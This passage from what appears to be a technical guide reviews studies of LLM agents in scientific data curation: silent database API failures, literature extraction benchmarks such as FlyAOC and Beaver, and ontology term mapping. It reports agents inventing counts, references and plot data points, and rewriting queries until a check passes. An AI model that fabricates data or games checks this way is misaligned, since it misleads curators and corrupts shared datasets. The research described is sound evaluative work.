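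An interface can also return too many records. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research interfaces with queries that contained small, plausible mistakes. Ten of them ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with the status code for success. In the gene database of NCBI, the US centre that also runs PubMed, users should select human genes by putting `human[orgn]` in the search term. A separate filter `organism=human` has no effect, so the test query returned 37,885 genes instead of 1,567. UniProt returned 55,460 records instead of 666. The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which returned 691 times the correct number.

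Three interfaces, including the one for Europe PMC, dropped a filter if its value contained a typing error, such as a malformed year. Six of the 14 interfaces that Dip and colleagues could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested and reported no error. Of the 15 interfaces, 11 had at least one of these faults. ClinicalTrials.gov rejected misnamed filters but shortened long pages without warning.

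A wrong filter value can also produce an empty result. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied commercial data services. One search for people with the job level "vp" found 28,417, but the same search with "vice_president" found none and gave no error. Whether a bad request produced an error depended on how the service published its rules. If the machine-readable description listed the allowed values or format, bad requests produced an error in all 111 cases. If the rule appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 failed silently.

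Li and colleagues then tested language models on one such filter. Of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the models tried another value in 12% and never found one that worked. They told the user that no such records existed in 41% and invented a figure in 12%. After the allowed values were added to the machine-readable description, failures fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. The services are not scientific databases, and they came through a platform run by a company the researchers are affiliated with. But many scientific databases also use controlled terms that an agent could easily get slightly wrong.

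Models can drop a qualifier from a request without the database returning an error. In one car database, the condition filter's description was "used or new", although the filter also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 attempts and got a plausible list of the wrong cars. In the fasting job, an agent could similarly search for "diet" if a database's documentation does not mention "fasting".

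### Warnings and withheld values

Dip and colleagues also tested what agents do when they learn that a result is suspect. They built a catalogue of 400 artificial records and wrote 36 questions, each asking how many records met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only a count, so the agent could not inspect the records. The server corrupted its replies with one of six faults at a time: it dropped the last filter, ignored a particular field, ignored the word NOT, treated AND as OR, capped the total at five, or added one to the count. Each fault recurred on every call, so repeating a query gave the same number.

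Their harness, SilentGuard, detects most of these faults with extra queries to the same interface. For any conditions A and B, a correct interface satisfies

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

where N is the number of matching records. Suppose 240 samples passed quality control, of which 90 are tumours and 150 are not. Then 90 + 150 = 240. If the server ignores the tumour filter, all three queries return 240, and 240 + 240 is not 240. SilentGuard repeats this test for every condition in a query.

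Seven open-weight models answered the questions twice under each fault and twice with no fault. The table gives percentages of runs, averaged over the models.

| Treatment of a suspect count | Wrong count | Right count | No count given | Right count when there was no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 84.9 |
| Warning | 70.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 86.3 |
| Warning, and the prompt permits "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
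| Harness withholds the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 |

A warning alone changed little. Many agents mentioned it and reported lower confidence but still gave the number. Letting agents decline to give a number helped much more, although 0% to 59% of answers were wrong, depending on the model. When agents could decline but had no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong, so they needed both the evidence and the option to decline.

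SilentGuard's 1.7% comes from combining two rules. After a count fails the test twice, the harness hides it from the agent and then accepts only a count that has passed. It rejects any other count twice, then answers that the count cannot be determined. When Dip and colleagues applied the acceptance rule but left the suspect count visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong, partly because agents kept rewriting the query until some other count passed.

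The drawback is that under a fault the user almost never gets a number. Right answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because SilentGuard also withholds answers when the fault leaves the count correct. For example, a server that ignores NOT can still correctly answer a question without a NOT in it, but it fails SilentGuard's test, which uses one. If a quarter of all calls were faulty, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of those wrong. Without a check, they would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong. For a database that other researchers rely on, using SilentGuard is usually better, since a curator can fill a gap later but may never notice a wrong number.

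Larger models also needed the check. Three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of runs with faults when they lacked the check, and in at most 1.4% when they had it. The check protects less well against faults it was not designed for. In tests of six new fault types, run without a model, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. Curators also need lists of records more often than counts. When the task was to list the matching records, the check reduced wrong lists under new faults from 37.8% to 11.5%, but it also reduced correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1%.

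Agents can recover if the error message specifies what to change. On nine real interfaces, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation in which one filter name was slightly wrong. Without a check, 89.8% of answers were wrong. SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3%, and 69.5% of answers were right. A simple part of the harness achieved nearly all of this improvement by rejecting any filter that was not on the interface's published list. With correct documentation and no check, agents were right 92.1% of the time. Keeping the reference notes in a skill up to date therefore prevents many of these errors.

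### Tests for a retrieval

A curator can add a few tests to the retrieval script so that they run on every download, whether or not the agent suspects a problem.

**Comparing the returned count with the reported total** can reveal missing records. In the liver example, it would show that only 1,000 of 10,000 records were returned. The script may have to request the total explicitly, as with ClinicalTrials.gov. If the interface gives no total, a return of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000 records suggests a limit. Records may be missing even when the counts match, because an interface can report the page size as the total.

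When a database returns records in pages, the script should request pages until the interface returns no next-page token, then count the distinct identifiers. Ten pages of 1,000 records should give 10,000 distinct identifiers. If they give 9,400, some pages overlap and other records may be missing. Small differences can be harmless in a live database. Li and colleagues saw one total change from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 between two calls.

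Before downloading a list of mouse liver proteins, for example, the curator picks a few proteins that belong in the result and one that does not, such as a rat protein. If one of the expected proteins is missing, the query is too narrow or the list is incomplete. If the rat protein appears, the interface has probably ignored the species filter. The curator can also change the filter from mouse to rat and check that the number of records changes. This second check caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names that Dip and colleagues tried it on. If a search returns nothing until the script removes a filter, the filter's value may be wrong, but the unfiltered records do not answer the original question.

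**The agent should treat a missing field as unknown.** If the wrapper returns no tissue for a protein, the table entry should be "not returned", not "not found in liver". Singh and colleagues found that Expression Atlas, a database of gene expression, could return values without stating which of two common units they were in. In that case, the agent should leave the unit as unknown until it finds the unit in the source. A curator can see which fields the wrapper has dropped by opening a few records on the database's website.

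These tests can't detect a wrong query if its results are consistent. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 wrong answers that had got past SilentGuard on real interfaces. In 38 of them, the counts added up because the agent had written a different but valid query, for example by searching for plain words instead of searching a specific field. The script should save the exact query with the data, the date and the total, so the curator can see what the agent searched for.

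## Finding papers and extracting facts from them

An agent can miss data without any sign of it when searching the literature, just as it can when querying a database. Suppose 50 papers report how fasting changes gene expression in mouse liver, and the agent finds 40 of them. It builds a tidy table from those papers, and nothing in the table shows that ten are missing.

### From a question to a row with a source

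Extraction needs a schema that lists the fields in each row and gives each a definition and a unit. Without one, an agent may record "fasting time" in days for one paper and "hours without food" for the next. *Self Driving Datasets* (Jones, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Starling, a system that builds biomedical datasets from PubMed and drafts its own schema. Starling extracts records from a few sample papers without fixed fields, derives one set of fields from those records, and freezes it before processing the rest. Its dataset on how well the body absorbs drugs taken by mouth includes a field for whether the subjects had eaten, because food can affect absorption.

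The agent then searches for papers. Authors use different words for the same thing, so the fasting job needs separate queries for "fasting", "food deprivation" and "starvation". The agent often selects which papers to read by title and abstract alone, so it could wrongly reject a paper about muscle even though the paper's supplement also covers liver.

The agent gathers the scattered evidence for one row by reading the text in its prompt, opening supplementary spreadsheets with a script and examining figures as images. A figure legend might be the only place that explains which group is the control. If an old paper exists only as a scan, software has to turn the page image into text first, which can garble numbers.

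Finally, the agent fills in the row and records where each value came from. A precise location, such as "paper 17, supplementary table 3, liver sheet, row 411", lets a curator check the value in seconds. "Paper 17" alone is too vague if the supplement has 12,000 rows.

Google DeepMind's dataset tool for Antigravity, Dataset Curator, follows a similar order. Abdullahi describes a three-step workflow that begins with schema alignment, in which scientists and the agent agree on the fields. Researchers can trace each extracted measurement back to its source. The same release upgraded Paper Finder, a skill for the search step. The time-saving claim for Dataset Curator includes no error rate or count of missed papers, so measured evidence on both comes from other systems.

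### How a missed paper becomes a missing record

Losses in searching and in reading multiply. If the agent finds 40 of the 50 papers and extracts 90% of the findings in each, and all papers hold equally many findings, the table contains

0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

of the records it should contain. Checking every row against its source would not reveal the loss.

The ten missing papers are unlikely to be a random sample, just like the records missing from a truncated download. They may be older, use different vocabulary or be behind a paywall. If they are the only papers that studied short fasts, the table will make it look as if nobody has.

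Agents seem to be worse at finding papers unsupervised than at extracting facts from them. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, asked "deep research" agents, which search the web and compile reports, to rebuild a published dataset from scratch. The agents missed references or invented them, and most produced data that diverged from the original. Invented references are easier to catch than missed ones, because a curator who looks them up won't find them. The researchers also cite a 2025 study by Clark and colleagues, in which search workflows based on language models missed 68–96% of the relevant studies and extracted 4–31% of items incorrectly, though those models are now old.

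Starling checks for relevant text that it has missed. Its corpus of 22.5 million articles is too large for a model to read in full for every job, so it filters the text, for example by keeping only passages that mention both a small molecule and the blood–brain barrier. One agent proposes the filters. A second agent examines passages that closely match the topic but that all the filters exclude, and judges which are relevant. Jones and colleagues call the relevant share of these passages the recall gap. If it exceeds 15%, the first agent loosens a filter or adds another, up to a fixed number of filters.

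A recall gap of 15% means that 15% of the closely matching passages the filters excluded are relevant, not that 15% of the records are missing. Suppose the filters keep 100,000 relevant passages. If they exclude 10,000 closely matching passages, the dataset loses 1,500 relevant ones. If they exclude a million, it loses 150,000, more than the filters kept. The estimate also leaves out papers that were never in the corpus, such as those whose licence forbids use by AI.

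Comparing extracted records with existing databases provides an independent check. Starling's records covered 96.1% of the entries in a standard dataset on oral absorption and 90.8% of UniProt's entries on where human proteins sit in the cell. They covered only 31.5% of a set of toxicity measurements and 41.9% of ClinVar, a database of genetic variants and disease. Starling had extracted three million gene–disease records, six times as many as ClinVar holds, so a new dataset can be much larger than an existing one and still lack most of its entries.

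### FlyAOC, a test of the whole job

Most benchmarks give the agent the right document and test only the extraction. *FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) also requires the agent to search for the papers. It covers 100 genes of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and uses records from FlyBase, a long-running curated database of fly genetics. For each gene, the agent receives the symbol, a short description from FlyBase, and tools for searching 16,898 full-text papers and the relevant ontologies.

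The agent must list what the gene does, using Gene Ontology terms. It must also list where in the fly the gene is active, using terms for body parts and stages of development, although the main score counts only the body parts. Finally, it must list the other names the gene has had. Laboratories often discovered the same gene independently, so *Notch* also appears in the literature as *N*, *notch-1*, *Ax* and *fa*. An agent that searches only for the current name can miss papers that use an old one.

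The agent ranks its answers by confidence, and the benchmark scores only the first k of them. For the two ontology tasks, the score for one gene is

recall@k = (1/n) × Σ max sim(g, p)

Here n is the number of terms the experts recorded. For each expert term g, the formula finds the most similar term p among the agent's first k answers. It then adds up these similarities and divides by n. The similarity is 1 for an exact match and falls as the two terms lie further apart in the ontology. Suppose the experts recorded four terms for a gene. The agent found two exactly, gave a related term with similarity 0.6 for the third, and its closest term for the fourth had a similarity of 0.1. Its score is (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.675, although it found only half of the terms exactly. Gene names count only if they match exactly, ignoring capitalization.

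The value of k is 30 for gene function, 10 for expression and 20 for names, about four times the average number of expert answers. FlyAOC doesn't penalize wrong answers within the first k because a curator can check a list of candidates but would have to return to the literature to find a missing answer. The main scores therefore measure omissions and don't show how much checking the agent's list requires.

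The main experiment used GPT-5-mini in four harnesses. In the first, the model could look up ontology terms but had no access to the papers, so it relied on the short description and what it had retained from training. The second followed a fixed sequence of searching, reading, extracting facts and looking up ontology terms. In the single-agent harness, one agent chose its own steps and kept all the paper text in its context window. In the multi-agent harness, a coordinating agent sent papers to subordinate agents and received only the facts they had extracted.

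| GPT-5-mini | Gene function | Expression | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, no papers | 50% | 40% | 37% |
| Multi-agent, 1 paper per gene | 37% | 41% | 39% |
| Multi-agent, 16 papers per gene | 54% | 58% | 57% |

With sixteen papers, the agent scored 18 percentage points higher on expression and 20 points higher on synonyms than the model did from memory, but only 4 points higher on gene function. With a single paper, it scored lower on gene function than the model did from memory. The functions of well-studied genes probably appear so often in training data that the model can list many of them unaided, and FlyAOC includes only genes with plenty of literature. Memory would probably help less with obscure genes. An answer from memory also comes without a source passage, so a curator would still have to find the paper before accepting the record.

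How a harness manages context appears to matter. The single agent's scores for function and expression peaked before 16 papers, probably because relevant sentences get lost as raw text fills the window, though it also retrieved different papers and sometimes misused its tools. It also cost more than the multi-agent harness at every number of papers. In the multi-agent harness, however, a subordinate agent may leave out a detail when it condenses a paper. At 16 papers, the multi-agent harness came closer to the expert's term for 39% of the gene-function annotations, but the single agent came closer for 20%.

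Using earlier results to decide the next step also helped. Both agent harnesses can search again after finding that a gene has another name, or retry a lookup that returned the wrong ontology term. The fixed sequence can't do either, and it scored lower than both harnesses on expression and synonyms with the same number of papers. On gene function, its score was closer to theirs because it submitted many more candidate terms.

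Zhang and colleagues then ran six models in the multi-agent harness with 16 papers per gene.

| Model | Cost per gene | Answers per gene | Gene function | Expression | Synonyms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $5.89 | 29 | 57.1% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.40 | 23 | 53.6% | 58.5% | 57.3% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $15.81 | 30 | 59.7% | 58.4% | 46.4% | 54.8% |
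| MiniMax M2.5 | $0.62 | 26 | 53.1% | 54.5% | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | $2.74 | 17 | 47.6% | 50.7% | 48.6% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.74 | 9 | 23.7% | 23.3% | 26.9% | 24.7% |

The averages of the first four models are within each other's margins of error, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 40 times as much as GPT-5-mini. DeepSeek submitted few answers, and the benchmark gave a zero to its runs that failed or returned nothing, so its low score does not measure only how well it read papers.

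Agents found some kinds of fact more easily than others. With 16 papers, the multi-agent harness missed 34% of molecular functions, such as the reaction an enzyme carries out, and 50% of biological processes. Authors tend to state molecular functions directly, while a curator often has to infer biological processes from an experiment.

FlyAOC is easier than real curation because agents lose no points for facts found only in papers they could not obtain. The corpus contains only 24% of the papers since 2000 that FlyBase cites, because many others are behind paywalls. The score leaves out facts that the available text does not support, as judged by GPT-5 with spot checks by experts, but a curator who wanted complete records would still need those facts. The task is also harder in one way, because the agents received only text, without the microscope images that often show where a gene is active.

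The reference data are also incomplete, so a correct fact earns no credit if FlyBase's curators have not yet recorded it. Newer models have replaced the ones in the table. A stronger model might search more persistently, but no FlyAOC score shows how much of this gap the newer models have closed.

### How often the extracted values are right

When the agent has the right paper, its accuracy depends heavily on how much of the record it has to assemble. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 96.5 out of 100 on PubTables-1M, which tests whether software can recover the layout of a table. The same agent scored 58.5 on complete records from clinical trials of Alzheimer's drugs. Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran this comparison. For the trial records, they used 23 papers that expert curators had already processed and checked 20 of the most important fields. They matched each expert row with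 the agent's most similar row and averaged the agreement over the fields, so the score fell for missing rows but not for surplus ones.

Codex with GPT-5.4 did no better, at 58.6. Beaver, a harness built by the same group, scored 81.0 with the same model. It splits the job into four stages, starting with facts about the whole paper and moving on to the results of each treatment group. It also has tools for viewing tables and reading plots, and it records the evidence for each value. The score fell to 60.5 without the stages, to 66.1 without the tools for tables and figures, and to 70.7 without the record of evidence. Evidence did not count towards the score, but recording it helped indirectly by making failures easier to diagnose while an agent was improving the harness. The agent used eight of the 23 test papers to make those improvements, which probably inflated Beaver's score somewhat.

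One paper in the set plotted results for every clinic visit. The experts and Beaver each produced 80 rows for it. The best of the ordinary agents produced 15, one for each group at the final visit. Its table omitted the course of the disease between the first and last visits, but would look complete to anyone who had not seen the figure.

Scores are higher on narrower tasks. MorphoBank, a repository for data on the anatomy of living and extinct species, had received 595 data files that used codes such as 0 and 1 to describe features without explaining them. The explanations were in the original papers and their supplementary files. *How an intern used LLMs to recover missing information* (Morton, 2026) reports that a Gemini-based tool extracted them with an average accuracy of 91.82% in one pass, before any correction. Two open-source models reached only 25.09% and 30.06%.

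The tool missed information in dense or irregular tables. It sometimes attached descriptions to the wrong feature when a section heading appeared on several pages. If a paper discussed a feature without dividing it into categories, the tool sometimes added plausible categories of its own. For example, if a paper described the shape of a tooth without defining categories for it, the tool might add "pointed" and "blunt". MorphoBank has used the tool on more than 400 papers, and its curators compare every description with the publication before it enters the repository.

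Curators should also compare a model's score with how well people agree with each other. In *OpenExtract* (2026), two researchers extracted 150 data points from ten health papers. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between one of the researchers and each of three language models ranged from 0.512 to 0.784. The researchers had discussed how to interpret the questions, and the prompts did not capture all of that discussion, so some of the gap may come from unwritten rules that a curator could put in a skill.

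### The right number with the wrong context

Romanov, Bax and Niederer measured extraction as well as search. They tested seven models on 18 papers, some from the 1980s, about how strongly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein that helps control the heartbeat. An expert wrote the instructions, and each model processed every paper five times. The score covered two binding values and five facts about the experiment, such as temperature and species. GPT-5.5 was right 95.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 90.6%.

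These three models got 97.1% of the binding values right on average, and the other four got 93.0%. But across the models, only 80.7% of answers correctly identified the form of the protein in the experiment, such as whether it was isolated or still part of a muscle fibre. The equivalent error in the fasting job would be to record a correct fold change under a 48-hour fast when the mice had fasted for 24 hours. A curator who searches the paper for the number will find it and may approve the row.

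Difficulty varied greatly from paper to paper. On one paper from 1987, Opus 4.7 scored 0% and Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%, though Opus did slightly better overall. In the hardest papers, the text gave one value while tables listed others, or two methods measured the same quantity. Two papers were available only as scans, and the text recognition had corrupted the exponents, an error that can turn 10⁶ into 106 and make the recorded value nearly 10,000 times too small.

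The same model also gave different answers on different runs. Of the facts the seven models had to extract, 76.4% were right in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five, and 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others. Kimi K2.6 scored 95.2% once and about 80% in its other four runs, so a curator who ran it only once could badly misjudge its accuracy. Romanov and colleagues recommend running each extraction at least five times and keeping the majority answer. This helps when answers vary, but it can't correct answers that are wrong every time.

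Comparing models also exposed errors in the experts' data, where almost all the models had disagreed with the experts. These included a wrong conversion factor and a temperature entered as 25°C when the paper had only "room temperature". The researchers reasonably corrected the reference data before scoring, but this raised the models' scores because nobody searched as hard for errors that the models and the experts shared.

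The models returned far more rows than the researchers had asked for. Even Opus 4.7, which returned the fewest extra rows, produced 1.9 of them for every expected row. Most of the extra data were real values from the papers, but they did not answer the researchers' question. A loose scope rule can therefore leave curators with hours of deleting rows, even when recall is high.

Accuracy also depends on who writes the instructions. On a subset of eight papers, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.3% when it wrote its own instructions instead of using the expert's, and Gemini's fell by 32.5 points. Gemini had skipped the background searches it was supposed to make before writing. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell most for the measurement method field, by 27.5 points. The expert's instructions had explained how to recognise each method, which again suggests that defining the fields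 that need interpretation is a good use of a curator's time.

Models are prone to similar mistakes with tables that have several subgroups. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) gives an example from a cancer trial whose results were split by the level of a protein in the tumour. A model that extracted the table in one pass made at least one error in 8 of the 12 rows and left out 2 rows. A system that used the same model, but first divided the document into separate pieces of text, tables and figures, got the whole table right. This is a single table chosen by the system's developers, but it fits with Beaver's results, since both harnesses gain from breaking the job into smaller parts. *Exploring LLMs for Scientific Information Extraction Using The SciEx Framework* (2025) found that its system also made errors when values were spread across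 several tables, because it could not reliably combine them.

Starling's records seem to contain fewer errors than some datasets made by hand. An audit of a widely used dataset on the blood–brain barrier found that 16.5% of its labels were wrong. When Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 judged samples of Starling's records, they rejected between 0.6% and 7.8%, depending on the dataset and the judge. The judges differed a good deal. Opus rejected 0.9% of the gene–disease records, for example, while GPT-5.4 rejected 5.7%. GPT-5.4 was also not an independent judge, because Starling had already removed records using a filter trained on GPT-5.4's judgments. These rates cover only the records that Starling kept, not the ones it missed.

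### Values read off figures

Some papers report their results only in a plot. To digitise a plot (turn its points back into numbers), an agent has to find each point's position in the image and convert it to a value using the scale of the axis. A point halfway between the marks for 10 and 100 has the value 55 on a linear axis but about 32 on a logarithmic axis, where the agent has to average the logarithms of the two marks. An agent that overlooks the type of axis gets believable but wrong numbers throughout the plot.

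Rameshbabu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Papers to Property Tables*, measured how much less reliable figures are than text. They had Gemini 3 Pro extract 37 fields from each experiment in 30 papers on how metals break under shock. They instructed the model to take a value from the text or a table if it was there, otherwise to try calculating it from other values with known equations, and to read it off a figure only as a last resort. An evidence log recorded which method the model had used. The researchers compared 11,967 data points with values they had extracted by hand, counting a number as correct if it was within 0.5%. They also ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the same papers to see how often the two models agreed.

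| Where the value came from | Gemini matched the manual value | Gemini and Claude agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Text or table | 94.93% | 89.26% |
| Calculation | 92.04% | 85.54% |
| Figure | 83.49% | 47.75% |

The overall accuracy of 94.69% mostly reflects extraction from text and tables, which supplied more than 80% of the data points. The researchers refined their instructions over several rounds, so a first draft of them would probably give lower accuracy. Accuracy dropped when a single paper contained more than about 500 data points.

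Many of the errors in reading figures were only a few per cent, which could be acceptable for some purposes, but others were large. In one plot, the model misread a multiplier of 10⁶ in the small print of the axis title as 10⁵, so its values were ten times too small. A curve with this error keeps its shape and looks normal when plotted. In another figure, the markers of two experiments overlapped, and the model assigned a value to the wrong experiment. For one strength measurement, Gemini read 0.45 gigapascals and Claude read 0.55 from the same figure. Running a second model and comparing the readings is therefore a cheap way to find doubtful figure values, though Rameshbabu and colleagues note that some disagreements come from an ambiguous paper rather than a misreading.

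Agents can also make up data points. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers at Idaho National Laboratory used coding agents to add test cases to TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials in fusion reactors. One case needed experimental data on how deuterium, another form of hydrogen, escapes from tungsten coated with thin oxide layers. The measurements were in a published figure with several curves, so the developers asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to digitise it.

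The agent followed some of the complicated trends, but it ignored some points and invented others. It reported no uncertainty about the result, and the developers ended up digitising the figure by hand. Bhave and colleagues don't report how many points were wrong, and one figure isn't enough to estimate an error rate. The case is still worrying because the data were meant to test a simulation. If the developers had kept the invented points, they could have adjusted a correct simulation to match them.

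Better tools reduce the problem. Beaver lays a calibrated grid over a plot so that the agent can read positions against known values. Without its tools for tables and figures, the agent went back to estimating by eye, and its score on the paper with 80 rows fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A curator should first look for the same numbers in the supplement or ask the paper's authors for them. If the figure is the only source, the agent can plot its extracted points at the original scale and lay them over the figure. The overlay shows missing points, invented points and most position errors, but not a misread multiplier, because the points still fall on the curve, so the curator has to check the multiplier in the axis title.

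## Mapping descriptions to standard terms

A value that an agent copies correctly from a paper is still in the paper's words. If one author writes "hepatic tissue" and another writes "liver", a search of the finished table for one phrase misses the rows that use the other. The curator therefore replaces each description with a term from an ontology, which gives each concept one identifier however authors word it.

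### From a description to a term

Evolutionary biologists describe anatomy in short phrases such as "sclerotic ossicles: greatly enlarged". Sclerotic ossicles are small bones in the eye. To map the phrase to a standard term, a curator first searches Uberon, an ontology of animal anatomy, for candidates. A search for the exact words may return nothing, because Uberon's label is "scleral ossicle". A search for "ossicle" alone could also return the small bones of the ear, so the curator compares the definitions to tell them apart.

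The next decision is how specific each term should be. "Bone" would be correct but too general, because a search for eye bones would miss the record. For the second half of the phrase, PATO, an ontology of qualities, has the term "size", but "increased size" is better because it records the direction of the change. A term can also be so specific that it adds detail the paper does not report.

Sometimes no single term fits a description. Dahdul, Manda and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation of phenotypes using ontologies*, give the example "lateral pelvic glands: absent in males". Their curators combined existing terms to represent the entity, a gland that is part of the lateral region of the pelvis of a male organism, and paired it with the quality "absent". Another trained curator could build a different expression for the same glands, so exact matching is often a poor way to score this work.

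### Invented identifiers, wrong labels and wrong terms

An agent can invent an identifier, such as GO:9999999, that belongs to no term. It can also attach the wrong label to a real identifier. AI4Curation, a set of guides for curators, gives the example of GO:0005515 labelled "DNA binding" when its correct label is "protein binding". An agent can also choose a real term, correctly labelled, that does not describe what the paper reports. For example, it might record GO:0005515, "protein binding", when the paper shows that a protein binds DNA.

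A validator can detect invented identifiers and labels that don't match their identifiers. The documentation of LinkML, a language for describing data formats, recommends that agents always supply the identifier and label together. With the identifier alone, one wrong digit can produce another real term, and the validator has no label to compare it with. Even with both, an agent can repair a mismatch in the wrong way. If it meant "DNA binding" but gave the identifier for "protein binding", it could look up the right identifier or change the label to "protein binding". Both repairs pass validation, but changing the label leaves the wrong term in the data, and the validator can no longer detect the error.

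Models invent identifiers mostly when they write them from memory. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had three models assign codes from SNOMED CT, an ontology of clinical terms, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. Without a lookup, 10.9% to 19.3% of the codes did not exist in the current US edition. Many of these broke the format rules because the models usually got the last digit wrong, which in every SNOMED CT code is a checksum calculated from the other digits. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave codes from a different vocabulary. About 4% of the distinct codes were real but retired, so a validator should check that a code is still active as well as that it exists.

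When the models had to choose from a list of retrieved candidates, invented codes almost disappeared. GPT-5.2 invented none, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented one each.

Wrong terms were a bigger problem. When Opus received the exact phrases to code and had no lookup, 45.3% of its codes matched the reference, 13.6% did not exist, and the remaining 41% were real codes for something else. The lookup did not solve this. When Opus had to find the phrases itself, its precision fell from 68% without the lookup to 20% with it, perhaps because the lookup offered only the five candidates with the most similar names. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because Born and colleagues re-annotated the test data with a competing tool that their employer sells. A model therefore lost points whenever it chose a slightly broader or narrower code than the tool did.

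Models have more trouble recalling identifiers for rare terms. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) found that two older models almost always failed on terms that authors rarely use. But Born and colleagues found only a very weak link between a concept's rarity and invented codes, and the phrases that most often led models to invent codes were common abbreviations from blood tests. An agent should therefore look up common terms too.

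### When a lookup returns the wrong candidates

*Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* (Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues, 2026) shows how wrong terms can pass a lookup. The study used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to label gene-expression experiments with the mouse strain or cell line (a laboratory-grown population of cells) that the researchers had used. It compared these labels with those that curators had already assigned in the Gemma database. GPT-4o correctly annotated 77% of 6,013 mouse experiments and 59% of 3,377 cell line experiments. A program that searched the text for strain names got only 6% of the mouse experiments right, mainly because it also matched names that did not apply.

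The list of 156 mouse strains fitted into the prompt, but the list of 46,032 cell lines was too long, so a similarity search picked 50 candidates and GPT-4o chose among them. In one experiment on "BJ cells", the search ranked the right term 87th, so GPT-4o never received it and chose "BJ-derived cell line" instead. In another, the search ranked the right term 13th, but GPT-4o chose a specific cell line, RCB1991, without any evidence for it.

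GPT-4o also turned the mouse strain FVB into FVB/NJ, a more specific strain that the source did not mention. The model had to supply a quotation with each answer, and this quotation contained only "FVB", so a curator could find the error by comparing the answer with the quotation. Other text in a record can also mislead a model. *Toward Total Recall* (Sundaram, Gonçalves and Musen, 2025) reports that GPT-4 sometimes changed a correct tissue, "blood", to "lung", probably because the record mentioned lungs elsewhere.

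The comparison with Gemma also revealed errors by the curators in 230 mouse experiments and 17 cell line experiments. For example, they had recorded one strain as FVB, although the paper's methods section specified FVB/N. Rogic and colleagues corrected these annotations before the final scoring. However, the curators reviewed only the experiments for which the GPT-4o and Gemma annotations differed, so an error that appeared in both counted as correct.

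### Agents and curators on the same phenotypes

Newer agents do much better when they can search the ontologies themselves and have written instructions. In *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes*, Balhoff and Lapp (2026) gave agents the task that Dahdul and colleagues had set for human curators in 2018. The task covers 203 characters (features that vary between species) from seven publications on vertebrates. Each character has states, such as "absent" and "present", and there are 463 states in all. Three curators, each with at least a year's experience, annotated every state independently. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a gold standard of 617 annotations, each pairing an entity with a quality.

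Balhoff and Lapp built a workspace, a folder that contained everything an agent needed. It held the character descriptions, the original publication as a PDF, four ontologies, the curators' annotation guide, a skill and a validator. The skill had six steps:

1. Read the relevant section of the publication.
2. Split each description into entities and qualities.
3. Search the ontologies for matching terms.
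4. Combine terms if no single term fits.
5. Write each row with the identifier and label of every term.
6. Run the validator and correct the rows until it finds no errors.

The validator flagged identifiers that did not exist, labels that did not match, retired terms, unbalanced parentheses and errors in the file's structure. It could not check whether a term fit the description.

Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini ran in Codex. After a trial round, Balhoff and Lapp improved the skill, for instance by requiring agents to read the publication before annotating. They had used the first 50 characters to make these improvements, so they compared the models only on the other 153, which have 344 states.

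To score the annotations, they used semantic similarity, which measures how closely two annotations are related in the ontology. One such measure is the Jaccard similarity of two terms A and B:

J(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

S(A) is the set containing A and all the more general terms above it. The formula divides the number of terms the two sets share by the number of distinct terms in the two sets combined. Suppose that in a simplified ontology "increased size" and "decreased size" are both kinds of "size", and "size" is a kind of "quality". The experts chose "increased size". If the agent chose "size", the sets share two of three terms, and the score is 2/3, or 0.67. If it chose "decreased size", the opposite of the right answer, the sets share two of four terms, and the score is still 2/4, or 0.5.

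Two other measures adapt precision and recall. Partial precision is the average Jaccard score between each of the agent's annotations for a state and the most similar expert annotation, so surplus annotations lower it. Partial recall is the average score between each expert annotation and the agent's most similar one, so omissions lower it.

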